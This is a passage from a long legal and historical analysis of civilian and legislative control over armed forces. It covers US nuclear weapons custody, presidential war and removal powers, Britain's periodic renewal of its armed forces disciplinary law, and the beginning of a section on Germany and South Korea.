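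Wellerstein (2012), in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, found no single decision that ended civilian custody. Civilians held all but a few dozen of about 1,000 bombs when Eisenhower took office in 1953, but by the time he left in 1961 the military held 90% of some 18,000. Wellerstein attributes the change to the Soviet threat, to later commissioners who fought less hard than Lilienthal, and to new weapons with the nuclear material sealed inside. He warns against making too much of the new designs, because engineers could have kept the material removable if civilian custody had been the priority, and the sealed weapons were partly the result of choosing speed instead.

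### Plugs, codes and pairs of people

The question of who actually holds a weapon arose again when the United States began putting nuclear weapons on its allies' aircraft and missiles. American law still required American custody, which the Pentagon interpreted to mean that nobody could gain access to a weapon without authorization except by force. Some allied fighters carried American bombs and were ready to take off within 15 minutes, with an American guard beside them. In 1960 Representative Chet Holifield told a hearing that a guard might be enough while an aircraft was on the ground, but that custody plainly ended "after the wheels are up".

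For slower weapons, a US custodian held the arming plug, without which the warhead could not detonate, until he received an authentic order. The United States used the same method at home, where National Guard crews ran more than half of the country's active air defence units in the late 1960s. These crews were not Defense Department employees and could not have custody of nuclear warheads, so a federal detachment at each Guard missile site controlled the plugs.

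A permissive action link is a coded lock inside the weapon that does the plug's job from a distance, preventing anyone from arming the weapon without the right code. A higher headquarters holds the code and sends it to the crew only with an authorised order. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962. They restored part of the protection that civilian custody had provided, because someone who stole a bomb could no longer set it off without the code. A code can also be sent across an ocean far faster than a capsule.

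Under the two-person rule, two authorised people must be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or carries out a critical step, and each must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In an underground missile control centre, two officers check an order separately and must then turn their launch switches together. The switches are too far apart for one person to reach both, and normally a second crew elsewhere must also act before a missile can launch.

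### Who builds, who holds and who decides

A large part of the 1946 division survives in the Department of Energy, which inherited the commission's weapons work in 1977. Its National Nuclear Security Administration owns the laboratories that design warheads and the plants that build, repair and dismantle them, although contractors run most of these sites. The Defense Department states what weapons it needs, supplies the missiles, submarines and bombers, and keeps the finished warheads. In nearly the same words as the 1946 law, 42 USC 2121 still lets the President direct the delivery of weapons to the Defense Department.

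This division gives the Energy Department some independence. The directors of its three weapons laboratories must report every year on whether the warheads remain safe and reliable, and the military cannot replace the directors if it dislikes their findings. But because the Energy Department pays for the warheads, the services, like a combatant commander borrowing an air-defence battery, have little incentive to ask for less.

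None of these arrangements divides the decision to use the weapons. Only the President may order a nuclear attack. He needs nobody's agreement, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs cannot veto the order. The President would normally consult advisers first, but he does not have to. He identifies himself with a code to officers at a military command centre, who confirm that the order came from him and send it to the crews. They do not judge whether the order is wise. An officer could refuse an order he thought unlawful, though he would have only minutes to decide.

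The President can also delegate this power in advance. Wellerstein notes that Eisenhower pre-authorised the use of nuclear weapons in air defence in 1956, and the next year issued directives that let commanders use them in certain other situations without asking him.

In 2018 the political scientist Richard Betts and the law professor Matthew Waxman proposed that two cabinet members should have to certify any order for the first use of nuclear weapons, one confirming that the order was genuine and the other that it was legal. This is the kind of shared wartime decision that Hamilton opposed. His objection is strong if enemy missiles are minutes away, but much weaker if the President is planning to strike first and can choose the day.

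### What speed did to separate possession

Separate civilian possession of nuclear weapons ended under pressure to make them available for use more quickly. The Atomic Energy Commission had exclusive custody of complete weapons for little more than four years, while the country had few bombs and no quick way to use them. Congress had also let the President alone order transfers to the military, and his military advisers were telling him that delay could lose a war. Requiring Congress to approve each transfer might have slowed the process but probably would not have stopped it, since many members wanted more weapons after the Soviet test of 1949.

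The divisions that lasted are those that cause little delay in a crisis. A separate department can build warheads because none need to be built during an attack. Requiring a code or a second officer adds seconds or minutes, whereas transferring a capsule could take hours.

Even these safeguards met resistance. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Strategic Air Command had set the unlocking codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros into the 1970s so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. Until the late 1990s, the Navy relied on several crew members having to act together to launch a submarine's missiles. It did not require a code from outside the submarine because it feared that the crew might lose contact with their commanders in a war.

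## Can Congress divide what the President commands?

The 1946 Act gave nuclear weapons to civilians but let the President move them on his own order, so no president had to defy Congress to get the bombs. Other statutes restrict him more directly. Presidents of both parties have answered that some of these limits are unconstitutional, usually by relying on one of three claims that are easy to confuse:

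- **Unitary executive theory:** the Constitution gives the President control of the whole executive branch, so he may direct its officers and fire them.
- **Exclusive power:** some military decisions belong to the President alone, and Congress may not regulate them.
- **Inherent power:** the President may act on the Constitution's authority where no statute authorises him.

A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. A president may be free to fire a disobedient general while a statute still binds them both. He may also have inherent power to rescue hostages abroad, but lose some of it once Congress passes a law on rescues. Only exclusive power lets him disregard a statute. In Los Angeles the government claimed an inherent power to protect federal property, but it needed an exclusive power to override the Posse Comitatus Act.

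### From a Danish ship to Guantánamo

In 1799, during an undeclared naval war with France, Congress authorised the Navy to stop American ships sailing to French ports. President John Adams's navy secretary told captains to seize ships sailing to or from those ports. Captain George Little seized the *Flying Fish* as it left one, and the ship turned out to be Danish. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), Chief Justice John Marshall thought the President might have had power to order such seizures if Congress had not legislated. But the law covered only ships sailing to French ports, so the order did not protect Little, who had to pay damages.

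Justice Robert Jackson turned this way of thinking into three categories in the 1952 steel seizure case, *Youngstown*. If a president orders 4,500 soldiers home from South Korea, leaving about 24,000 there, his legal position depends on what Congress has already done.

| Jackson's category | What Congress has done | Is the order lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| Congress has authorised the act | Passed a law permitting the reduction | Almost certainly; the President has his own power and all that Congress can give him |
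| Congress is silent | Set no minimum number of troops | Probably, because presidents have long moved troops without asking; Jackson called this area a "zone of twilight" |
| Congress has forbidden the act | Barred spending on a reduction below 28,500 until the Secretary of Defense certifies that it is safe, and he has not | Only if the decision belongs to the President alone; his power is "at its lowest ebb" |

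Congress has passed a law restricting the President's power to move troops. A president who ignored it would argue that deciding where soldiers serve is the essence of command. Congress would reply that it raises and pays the soldiers and can refuse to pay for moving them. Congress probably has the better argument about a peacetime garrison, but its argument would be weaker if the law kept troops in a losing battle.

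The Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to a wartime order in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006). President George W. Bush had set up military commissions to try prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, including Salim Hamdan, Osama bin Laden's former driver. The Court ruled that the commissions broke the rules Congress had made for military trials. It said that even if Bush could have created commissions without a statute, he could not disregard limits that Congress had set under its own war powers. Congress authorised new commissions that autumn, which put Bush in Jackson's strongest category.

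Presidents occasionally win even when they act against a statute, where their legal authority is weakest. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Court let the State Department ignore a law about how passports described Jerusalem, because only the President can recognise foreign governments. The Court has not yet let a president disregard a statute that governs the armed forces in this way.

### The dispute over exclusive power

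John Yoo, a law professor who worked in the Justice Department after the attacks of 11 September 2001, has made the best-known case that the President's command power is exclusive. He argues that Congress can refuse to fund a war or impeach the President, but cannot tell him how to fight. In his view, a legislature that could direct operations by statute would be a second commander, slower than the President and not responsible for the result.

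Yoo helped write a Justice Department memorandum in August 2002 on the federal law against torture. Jay Bybee, who later became the Ninth Circuit judge who urged his colleagues to rehear the Portland case, signed it. The memorandum defined torture very narrowly. It also concluded that Congress could not apply the law when the President ordered interrogations of enemy fighters, any more than it could dictate tactics on a battlefield. It did not discuss *Youngstown*, the obvious precedent against it.

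The memorandum leaked in June 2004, and Jack Goldsmith, who by then headed the same office, withdrew it. That December, the office issued a replacement that left out the argument about presidential power as unnecessary, since Bush had said that nobody was to use torture, but it did not say the argument was wrong. In January 2009, days before Bush's term ended, the office disowned the view that Congress has no say over the treatment of captured enemies.

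David Barron and Martin Lederman tested the claim of exclusive power against history in *The Commander in Chief at the Lowest Ebb* (2008). They found that Congress had regulated the conduct of wars since the founding, and that presidents before the Cold War had almost never claimed a right to ignore those statutes. Even Abraham Lincoln, who acted without Congress at the start of the Civil War, asked it to approve his actions. Barron and Lederman do accept one exclusive presidential power: Congress may not put someone outside the President's control in charge of the forces. Lederman later filed the brief on the meaning of "regular forces" that led the U.S. Supreme Court to ask for new arguments in the Illinois case.

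In *Deciphering the Commander-in-Chief Clause*, Prakash (2023) argues that the title "commander in chief" gives the President no exclusive authority over military operations, even in war, because earlier officers who held it had no such independence. Early presidents signed bills that regulated operations in detail and then tried to follow them. But Prakash thinks the rest of Article II gives the President power to direct and remove officers. On his account, Congress's and the President's powers overlap, and when the two conflict, the President must follow the statute.

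The historical evidence mostly favors Congress. Yoo's worry about a second commander is strongest for tactics, where Chief Justice Chase's exception for "the conduct of campaigns" supports him. But few of the statutes that divide command deal with tactics. A law that determines who must approve a secret mission, or which officer may serve as Secretary, leaves tactical decisions to the President.

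### Who can be fired

Even if Congress may assign a military decision to a particular office, the President can usually fire the person who holds that office. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court treated removal as part of executive power and struck down a law requiring the Senate's consent to fire a postmaster. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), it let Congress protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without cause, reasoning that the commission's work was partly legislative and partly judicial.

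President Trump fired the commission's two Democratic members in March 2025 without alleging misconduct. Six Supreme Court justices ruled for him in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026 and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution created a hierarchy under one President, who must be able to remove those exercising his power. The same day, the Court upheld protection from removal for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the President can probably now remove the members of dozens of other commissions without cause.

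*Slaughter* changes little for the civilians who run the Pentagon, because the President could already fire them. It matters more to anyone who wants to create another Atomic Energy Commission. The 1946 Act let the President remove that commission's members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the same grounds that applied to Federal Trade Commission members. Congress probably could not give that protection today to a commission that enforced rules against private companies.

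The Court did not decide how its ruling applies to lower-ranking officials. Law professor Zachary Price argues in Notice & Comment's *Legal and Practical Independence after Slaughter and Cook* that the President doesn't need to be able to fire everyone, provided he or their superiors can control them another way. A soldier who disobeys a lawful order can go to prison, which may control him better than the threat of being fired.

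Military officers have had some protection from dismissal since 1866, when Congress feared that President Andrew Johnson would purge the Army occupying the South. The following year, Congress required him to send all his orders to the Army through General Ulysses Grant, whom he could not remove without the Senate's approval. This arrangement came close to taking command away from the President, and Congress soon repealed it but kept the rule on dismissing officers.

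Under section 1161 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, a commissioned officer may be dismissed only by a court-martial or, "in time of war", by the President's order. Other laws let boards of officers remove colleagues for poor performance or misconduct. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), the Supreme Court upheld the limit on dismissal, which dates from 1866, in the case of a naval cadet. Price (2021) notes in *Congress's Power over Military Offices* that the Court has since described *Perkins* as covering only junior officers with limited duties, so the limit's constitutionality is less secure for generals.

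The protection also covers less than it seems to. The President can remove an officer from command at any time, and three- and four-star officers hold their rank only while they hold certain posts. Most who lose such a post would retire. Brookings' *Does the president have the power to fire or punish military officers?* (2025) explains that a general who refuses to do so drops to a lower grade, with less pay and a smaller pension.

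The wartime exception is also uncertain, because American law has no agreed definition of "time of war". Congress has not declared war on Iran, but the United States has been fighting there since February 2026. *10 USC 123* also lets the President suspend the laws on officers' promotion, involuntary retirement and separation during a national emergency, which he may declare himself.

### Changing the person instead of the law

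When Trump dismissed General Brown as Chairman in February 2025, Secretary Hegseth also fired the head of the Navy, Lisa Franchetti. The New York Times' *Hegseth is purging military leaders with little explanation* (2025) found that Hegseth had fired or sidelined at least two dozen generals and admirals by that November. Axios' *All of the top military leaders who have exited under Hegseth* (2026) lists the Army's chief of staff, Randy George, who retired in April 2026 after Hegseth reportedly told him to step down. In September, only the Marine Corps and the Space Force still had the service chiefs Hegseth inherited, according to Axios' *Pentagon turmoil deepens as Hegseth consolidates control* (2026).

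Nearly everyone agrees that a president may choose his commanders. Lincoln changed his repeatedly, and a general who keeps his post against the President's wishes reflects poorly on civilian control. Hegseth has explained so few of the dismissals that outsiders cannot tell how many were related to a legal limit.

But a President can defeat a statutory division of authority by removing the official who holds the power. In 1833, federal law let only the Secretary of the Treasury move the government's deposits out of the Bank of the United States. President Andrew Jackson wanted them moved, and his Secretary, William Duane, refused. Jackson fired Duane and appointed Roger Taney, who gave the order.

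A president could do the same with the troops in South Korea. If the Secretary of Defense refused to certify that a reduction was safe, the president could appoint an acting Secretary who would. Congress would receive the certification, and the reduction would go ahead. Congress would have no easy way to show that the new Secretary didn't honestly believe it was safe.

Price thinks these laws are still worth having, because a president who fires someone loses time and political support. His view fits what happened in June 2020, when Defense Secretary Mark Esper publicly opposed using the Insurrection Act against protesters. Trump did not invoke it, and he waited until after the November election to fire Esper. But these losses shrink as dismissals become common, because the twenty-fifth general fired gets much less attention than the first.

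Removing lawyers may weaken statutory limits more than removing commanders would, because few people below the lawyers are in a position to question an order's legality. In February 2025, Hegseth moved to replace the top uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and said he did not want them to be obstacles to the President's orders.

Promotions are a less visible way to control who holds command. The Pentagon has struck officers' names from lists that selection boards had already approved. According to Just Security's *How Congress Can Regulate Military Promotions After Trump v. Slaughter*, the law sets no clear standard for doing so, and an indefinite delay can end an officer's chances without formal removal. The article argues that Congress can still fix this because *Slaughter* concerns people already in office, not those awaiting promotion. One House proposal would bar the Secretary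 from striking names, while another would require the Pentagon to explain a senior officer's dismissal within five days.

### Sending troops and bringing them home

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, over President Richard Nixon's veto, to try to recover its share of the power to send troops. The President must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. He must withdraw them after 60 days, or 90 if he needs the time to get them out safely, unless Congress authorises the fighting. Congress can order them out earlier by a concurrent resolution, which passes both chambers and does not go to the President for signature.

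Ten years later the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress cannot change anyone's legal position without giving the President a chance to veto the measure. Most lawyers think this makes the concurrent resolution unenforceable. Congress can use a joint resolution instead, but the President can veto it, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. A president who starts a war without a vote can therefore continue it with the support of only a third of one chamber.

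The Iran war has tested the War Powers Resolution more than any earlier conflict. In June 2026, the Senate adopted a House measure directing Trump to end the fighting. Zengerle (2026), in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, reported that this was the first time since 1973 that both chambers had approved such a direction. The Senate vote was 50 to 48, and the White House said the measure had "no significance", according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026). A day later, after a contentious meeting with Trump, some Republicans changed sides and a separate resolution failed.

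In July the administration told Congress that military action had restarted. CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support* reports that Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, counted 60 days from that notice and voted in September to end the war, although it had by then lasted more than six months. The measure failed 49 to 50. *Senate Kills House-Passed Resolution To End Iran War As Tillis Flips* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Tillis voted against another measure in November, which failed 48 to 51. The administration says the 1973 law is unconstitutional and does not bind it.

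Congress has had more success keeping troops where they are, because it can put limits into the yearly defence act, which presidents are reluctant to veto. The 2020 act contained the rule on South Korea, and the 2026 act brought it back and added a similar limit of 76,000 troops for Europe.

Trump signed the 2020 act but called the Korean provision unconstitutional in a signing statement, in which a president explains how he intends to read a new law. Such a statement does not change the law, but officials can learn from it what he expects of them. President James Buchanan did something similar in 1860, after Congress funded Washington's aqueduct on condition that Captain Montgomery Meigs supervise the work. Buchanan signed the bill, told Congress it could not choose an officer's duties for him, and later sent Meigs to a fort off Florida. Lawfare describes a recent executive branch letter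 that still relied on the Buchanan administration's view. Trump never cut the number of American troops in Korea below the limit in his first term, so his objection went untested.

### Why these disputes seldom reach a judgment

Federal courts require a plaintiff with a personal injury, and a general objection to the government's conduct is not enough. The cases they have decided usually involved someone with a concrete loss, such as a shipowner, steel companies, a prisoner, or a state that wanted its National Guard back. The President does not cause that kind of loss by withdrawing a brigade or continuing a war past the sixtieth day.

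Members of Congress have tried to sue in their own names. In 1999 a group of them argued that President Bill Clinton had broken the 60-day limit by bombing Yugoslavia. The D.C. Circuit dismissed their case, *Campbell v. Clinton* (2000), mainly because Congress had other ways to stop him, such as cutting off funding. Before the Gulf War, the judge in *Dellums v. Bush* (1990) rejected the claim that courts could never decide whether a war needed Congress's approval, but he refused to rule because a majority of Congress had not yet taken a position.

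Judges may also decline to rule because they consider a dispute a "political question" that the Constitution leaves to the elected branches, or because the fighting has ended before they can decide. They have good reasons to be cautious, since they have little information about the battlefield and no means of withdrawing an army. But their caution favours the President, who is already acting while opponents look for someone with standing to sue.

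### Immunity and pardons

Criminal law constrains the President even less. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), which arose from charges over the 2020 election, the Supreme Court ruled that a former president has absolute immunity for using his core constitutional powers. He has at least presumptive immunity for other official acts, which prosecutors can overcome only by showing that the charge would not intrude on the functions of the executive branch. He has no immunity for unofficial acts. Judges may not examine his motives when deciding whether an act was official.

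The majority called the core powers "conclusive and preclusive", Jackson's phrase for a power that Congress cannot limit. It listed command of the armed forces among the President's duties but did not decide whether every military order belongs in that core. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that a president who ordered SEAL Team Six to assassinate a political rival would be immune. The majority dismissed such examples as extreme but did not explain why she was wrong. A less extreme order, such as sending soldiers to make arrests in breach of the Posse Comitatus Act, would almost certainly count as official and would be very hard to prosecute.

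Immunity protects the President from punishment but does not make his order lawful. A court can still block the order, and a soldier who carries it out can still face charges, because the decision covers only the President. But the President can pardon that soldier for any federal crime, including one tried by court-martial, and can promise the pardon in advance. He cannot pardon state crimes, but a state prosecutor would have to overcome the defence in *In re Neagle*, which protects federal officers who reasonably believe they are doing their duty.

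## Britain: an army whose legal basis Parliament must renew

An American president can keep a war going with the support of a third of one chamber of Congress. British ministers can send troops to war without a vote in Parliament, but the law that requires those troops to obey orders expires every year unless both Houses extend it. Parliament first set such a time limit in 1689, when it could not be sure which king the army would fight for.

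### A mutiny at Ipswich

James II fled England in December 1688, after William of Orange landed with a Dutch army. Two months later Parliament's leaders offered the crown to William and his wife Mary, along with a declaration of rights that became law as the Bill of Rights in December 1689.

The Bill of Rights of 1689 bans "a standing army within the kingdom in time of peace" without Parliament's consent, but the ban does not cover the navy, an army kept abroad or an army raised for a war. It also doesn't specify how Parliament should give its consent. The method came out of a mutiny in March 1689, when William ordered a Scottish regiment near Ipswich to sail for the Low Countries. Hundreds of its men still regarded James as their king and set off for Scotland instead. William's Dutch cavalry caught them in Lincolnshire.

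English law did not allow William to hold courts-martial at home in peacetime. A jury could try a soldier for treason or theft, but no officer could lawfully flog or shoot him for refusing to march.

Parliament passed the first Mutiny Act within weeks. *An Act for punishing Officers or Soldiers who shall Mutiny or Desert*, on British History Online, repeats the rules that no army may be kept in peacetime without Parliament's consent and that nobody may be punished "by Martiall Law". It makes an exception for soldiers who mutiny or desert, because keeping an army together required "a more Exemplary and speedy Punishment" than the ordinary courts could give.

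The exception was narrow. A court-martial needed at least thirteen officers, none below captain, and nine of the thirteen had to agree to a death sentence. Soldiers remained subject to the ordinary courts, and the Act did not cover the militia. It took effect on 12 April 1689 and expired on 10 November, so William would have to ask Parliament again within seven months. Later Mutiny Acts added other offences, including plain disobedience.

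A soldier could sue an officer who punished him without statutory authority. In the 1740s a naval court-martial in Jamaica sentenced George Frye, a lieutenant of marines, to fifteen years in prison, far longer than the law allowed. He sued the admiral who had presided and won £1,000.

### What happened when the Act lapsed

The war with France ended in September 1697. William expected another war and wanted to keep a large army. Many members of the House of Commons wanted lower taxes and feared what a king could do with so many idle troops. That December the Commons voted to disband every regiment raised since 1680 and provided money for about 10,000 men. William kept more than that. The Commons elected in 1698 responded with an Act that cut the army in England to 7,000 men, all of them native subjects, so William had to send his Dutch guards home. He drafted a speech announcing that he would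 leave the country, but he signed the Act.

The Mutiny Act expired in April 1698, and Parliament did not pass another until the session of 1701–02, when a new war was close. For more than three years no statute allowed courts-martial in England, but the army did not collapse. Its officers presumably relied on dismissals and the civilian courts to maintain discipline.

So the device failed its first serious test, at least as a way to make a king reduce his army. William gave way because of money and a direct order to disband. The lapse also did not make the remaining 7,000 soldiers illegal, since Parliament had set their number by statute and was paying them. But this was a small army in peacetime, and a general about to fight the French could hardly have gone three years without a way to punish deserters.

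The Mutiny Act mattered more in 1784. George III had dismissed a government with a majority in the Commons and installed William Pitt, who kept losing votes there. Charles James Fox's opposition delayed renewing the Act, which was due to expire in late March. If Pitt had called an election before the renewal, the army might have been without a disciplinary law for weeks, so he waited. The deadline helped to keep him facing a hostile Commons through the winter. By 8 March Fox's majority had shrunk to a single vote, and his side let the bill through. Pitt then called the election and won it, so the King kept the minister he wanted.

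### From yearly Acts to yearly orders

Parliament went on passing Mutiny Acts every year until 1879, when it merged them with the Articles of War, the Crown's own disciplinary code. The Army Act of 1881 replaced the merged law, but it had no force unless Parliament passed a short Act each year to renew it. These annual Acts also stated how many soldiers the Crown could keep.

In 1955 Parliament changed the cycle to a full Act every five years, with a continuation order in each year between. Naval discipline had rested on permanent law, because the Bill of Rights clause covers only an army, but it joined the same cycle in 1971. The Armed Forces Act 2006 replaced the three services' separate disciplinary codes. It has been the relevant legislation since 2009, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Armed Forces Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026).

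A continuation order extends the 2006 Act by up to a year. Both Houses must approve the order in draft but can't amend it. In the Commons, a small committee usually debates it for no more than 90 minutes. The five-yearly bill gets far more attention because members can amend it and ministers need it to pass.

### What would lapse, and what would not

The 2006 Act provides nearly all of the legal framework for command, discipline and justice in the forces, as well as rules on enlistment, pay and complaints. But much of what makes up an army rests on other law.

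| Matter | If the 2006 Act expired |
|---|---|
| The offence of disobeying a lawful command | It would lapse |
| Courts-martial, and commanding officers' powers to punish | They would lapse |
| Service police powers under the Act | They would lapse |
| The Act's rules on enlistment, pay and complaints | They would lapse |
| Soldiers' allegiance to the King | It would continue |
| Ordinary criminal law | It would continue, through civilian police and courts |
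| Ministers' authority to direct the forces | It would continue, but they could not punish disobedience |
| Money Parliament had already voted | It would remain available |
| The Reserve Forces Act 1996 | It would stay in force, but courts-martial could not enforce it |

If the Act expired at midnight and a corporal refused to board a flight to Estonia the next morning, he would have committed no offence, and his commanding officer could not detain or fine him. The army could not discipline him under employment law either, because soldiers do not have contracts of employment. If he punched the sergeant who gave the order, civilian police could still arrest him for assault.

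Ministers tend to describe the effect of renewal more broadly. In a speech reprinted by Westminster Brief, the minister who opened the Lords debate in July 2026 said that it preserves the legal basis for the forces' "continued existence". He added that the Bill of Rights gives Parliament, rather than the King or the executive, authority to control them. The first claim is doubtful because the disciplinary law lapsed in 1698 and a lawful army continued without it. The second is misleading because Parliament controls whether there is a peacetime army and how officers may punish its members, while ministers decide what the army does.

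### The 2026 renewal

The previous five-yearly Act, passed on 15 December 2021, allowed continuation orders only until the end of 2026. The latest order expires on 14 December that year. Ministers could ask both Houses to approve another, but it could add only 17 days. Clause 1 of the new bill would allow yearly orders until the end of 2031.

Ministers introduced the bill on 15 January 2026. A select committee, whose members can question witnesses, examined it in March and April. Most bills skip this stage. The Commons finished considering the bill on 22 June. In the Lords, the Conservative Earl of Minto said that the opposition "fully support the Bill" and wanted it to become law promptly.

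The Conservatives still helped to defeat the government over housing. The bill would set up a Defence Housing Service to improve military family homes, but peers objected that it did too little for people in single living accommodation, which includes barracks blocks. Forces News' *Armed Forces Bill* cites a government report in which 39% of personnel said living in this accommodation made them want to leave the services. On 20 October, peers voted 259 to 173 for a Liberal Democrat amendment creating a "military homes standard". According to the Liberal Democrats' *Lib Dem peers secure ‘Military Homes Standard’ amendment to Armed Forces Bill*, the standard would be legally binding and would stop single living accommodation from falling below the Decent Homes Standard.

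The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. It rejected an amendment that had removed some of the bill's wording, restored the words and proposed changes to them. The papers' titles do not identify the wording, so this disagreement may not have been about housing. The Lords considered the Commons' response on 1 December.

On 2 December, twelve days before the order expired, UK Parliament's *Armed Forces Bill* (2026) listed no royal assent, the formal approval that turns a bill into an Act.

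When Parliament renews the army's disciplinary law close to the deadline, that does not mean it was about to let the law lapse. In 2021, peers wanted civilian courts to try murder and rape charges arising in the United Kingdom. The Commons refused, the peers gave way, and the renewal bill became law about two weeks before the final deadline.

The deadline gives the Lords unusual power for an unelected chamber. The Commons can normally override the Lords on a bill like this, but doing so takes about a year, and in late November it had only weeks. Peers could therefore make the disciplinary law lapse by refusing to agree. They are very unlikely to do so, because voters would blame them for leaving the forces without courts-martial over a dispute about barracks. Ministers know this and can wait for peers to back down. The deadline thus puts pressure on both sides, and it probably favours amendments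 that the government can easily accept.

### Fewer votes on the reserves

The same bill would reduce one of Parliament's other controls. Each year the Ministry of Defence asks the Commons to approve the maximum size of the forces in votes called Votes A. The annual Army Acts once served this purpose by stating a number of soldiers. The government's *Armed Forces Bill 2026* explains that the bill would remove the Votes A "reporting requirements" for reserve forces and commitments, which are agreements by reservists to take on extra service. The yearly limit on the regular forces would remain.

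"Reporting" understates these clauses, which the Ministry of Defence itself puts under the heading "Parliamentary control of Armed Forces numbers and commitments". With a vote, Parliament can refuse to have more reservists, rather than just being told how many there are.

The loss might be small, because ministers ask for higher limits than they need and the Commons rarely debates them. Reservists were also arguably never the worry in 1689, since the first Mutiny Act left out the militia, and civilians who train at weekends are of little use to a king who wants to rule without Parliament.

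But this bill would also let ministers call on reservists for longer and at an older age. A reservist called out in a national emergency can currently serve at most three years, counting any full-time service in the previous six. Someone who has served two of those years can be made to serve only one more. The bill would let the Defence Secretary ignore the earlier service, so the same person could be made to serve another three. He would have to report his order to Parliament without delay. The maximum age for recalling former personnel would rise from 55 to 65, and ministers could recall them while preparing for a war, before an attack was imminent. The government also hopes to expand the active reserve by 20% when it has the money.

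Russia's war in Ukraine makes a larger reserve easy to justify, but ending Parliament's yearly vote on the reserve's size is harder to justify just as ministers plan to depend on the reserve more. Keeping the vote would take very little government time.

### Ministers still decide where the army goes

None of these laws gives Parliament a say over where the army fights. Ministers send troops abroad under the royal prerogative, the powers of the Crown that ministers now exercise without a statute. They do not need Parliament's prior consent, whereas the law in Germany and South Korea requires the legislature's consent. British courts have been very reluctant to review a decision to use force.

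Since 2003 a convention has partly filled the gap. A convention is a political practice that officials feel bound to follow but no court will enforce. On 18 March 2003 Tony Blair let the Commons vote on invading Iraq, and he was ready to resign if he lost. The Commons approved the invasion by 412 to 149. Tens of thousands of British troops were already in the region and the fighting began two days later, so a defeat would have been extremely awkward for the government and its allies.

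In 2011 the government acknowledged a convention that the Commons should have a chance to debate military action before it starts, except in an emergency. The strongest evidence that the convention can restrain a prime minister came in August 2013, when David Cameron asked the Commons to support strikes on Syria after a chemical attack. He lost by 285 votes to 272 and called off British participation, though he could legally have gone ahead.

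Later events showed the convention's limits. In 2015 it emerged that British pilots serving with allied forces had bombed targets in Syria before the Commons approved any British strikes there. In April 2018 Theresa May joined American and French strikes on Syria without a vote, citing the need for speed and secrecy. Rishi Sunak did the same in January 2024, when British aircraft attacked the Houthis in Yemen. In each case the prime minister answered questions in the Commons after the strikes.

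A prime minister decides what counts as an emergency, and can usually argue that an operation depends on surprise. The convention therefore works best for operations with a long public build-up, such as Iraq in 2003, and poorly for a single night of air strikes, even though such strikes can start a longer war. Ministers argue that a statute would slow them down and invite lawsuits over the meaning of "conflict" or "emergency". But a statute could limit delay by allowing urgent action and requiring a vote within days. The risk of lawsuits is a more serious objection, because soldiers might not know whether their orders were lawful until a court ruled.

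Parliament could write such a rule into the five-yearly bill, which gives it a regular chance to bargain with ministers about the forces. The bill that reached the Lords in June 2026 contained no such rule. Refusing to renew the 2006 Act would be an unworkable way to stop a war, because it would remove the legal basis for disciplining troops already in the field.

### Ritual, or a chance to ask questions?

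Critics can reasonably call the process a ritual. No one in Parliament wants the disciplinary law to lapse, and a government normally has the Commons majority it needs to renew it. Refusing renewal to punish a misbehaving government would harm the forces and public safety, so the threat is hard to believe. A yearly committee debate that nobody expects to change anything does little to restrain a minister.

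The renewal also does little against a short closure of Parliament. In 2019 Boris Johnson tried to suspend Parliament for five weeks during the dispute over leaving the European Union. The armed forces' law would not have expired in that time, and the Supreme Court ended the suspension. The renewal is a stronger check on a long closure, which is close to the danger Parliament had in mind in 1689. A government that went much more than a year without Parliament would have an army whose members could disobey without facing a court-martial.

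The better case for renewal is about ordinary politics. Governments have many reasons to postpone a bill on military justice or damp barracks. Most departments can go years without putting their basic legislation before Parliament, but the Ministry of Defence has to bring a bill every five years, and members can use it to press other grievances. Peers did so over criminal trials in 2021 and housing in 2026. They might have lost both arguments, but ministers had to answer them before a fixed date.

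This scrutiny tends to concern how the state treats its soldiers, because that is mostly what the Act regulates, and it affects the choice of wars only indirectly. It also depends on Parliament being willing to use the opportunity, which is why the proposal to drop the reserves from Votes A matters a little more than it looks from the numbers. The British expiry date is at least harder to weaken through interpretation than the American two-year limit on army money, because a date leaves little room for legal argument.

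## Germany and South Korea: legislatures that approve or recall troops

A German government, unlike a British one, normally needs the consent of the Bundestag, the elected chamber of parliament, before it sends troops abroad. South Korea's constitution also requires the National Assembly's consent for missions abroad, but it lets the president declare martial law at home without that consent. The Assembly can then vote to end martial law, as it did on the night of 3 December 2024 while soldiers were breaking into its building.

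### Who commands Germany's forces

In the Weimar Republic, the German democracy that ended with Hitler, the president was supreme commander. Germany's president now has no command authority. West Germany gave that role to the defence minister, who answers to the Bundestag and commands the armed forces in peacetime under Article 65a of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution.

Under Article 115b, command passes to the chancellor once Germany declares a state of defence, which means that an armed attack on the country is under way or imminent. The declaration requires the consent of the Bundesrat, which represents the states, and two-thirds of the votes cast in the Bundestag, including those of a majority of its members. If the Bundestag cannot meet in time, a smaller committee drawn from both chambers can decide. If an attack has begun and nobody can decide at once, the state of defence legally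 begins when the attack does. The chancellor could therefore take command without a vote in a surprise attack. Germany has never declared a state of defence.

### Consent before a mission

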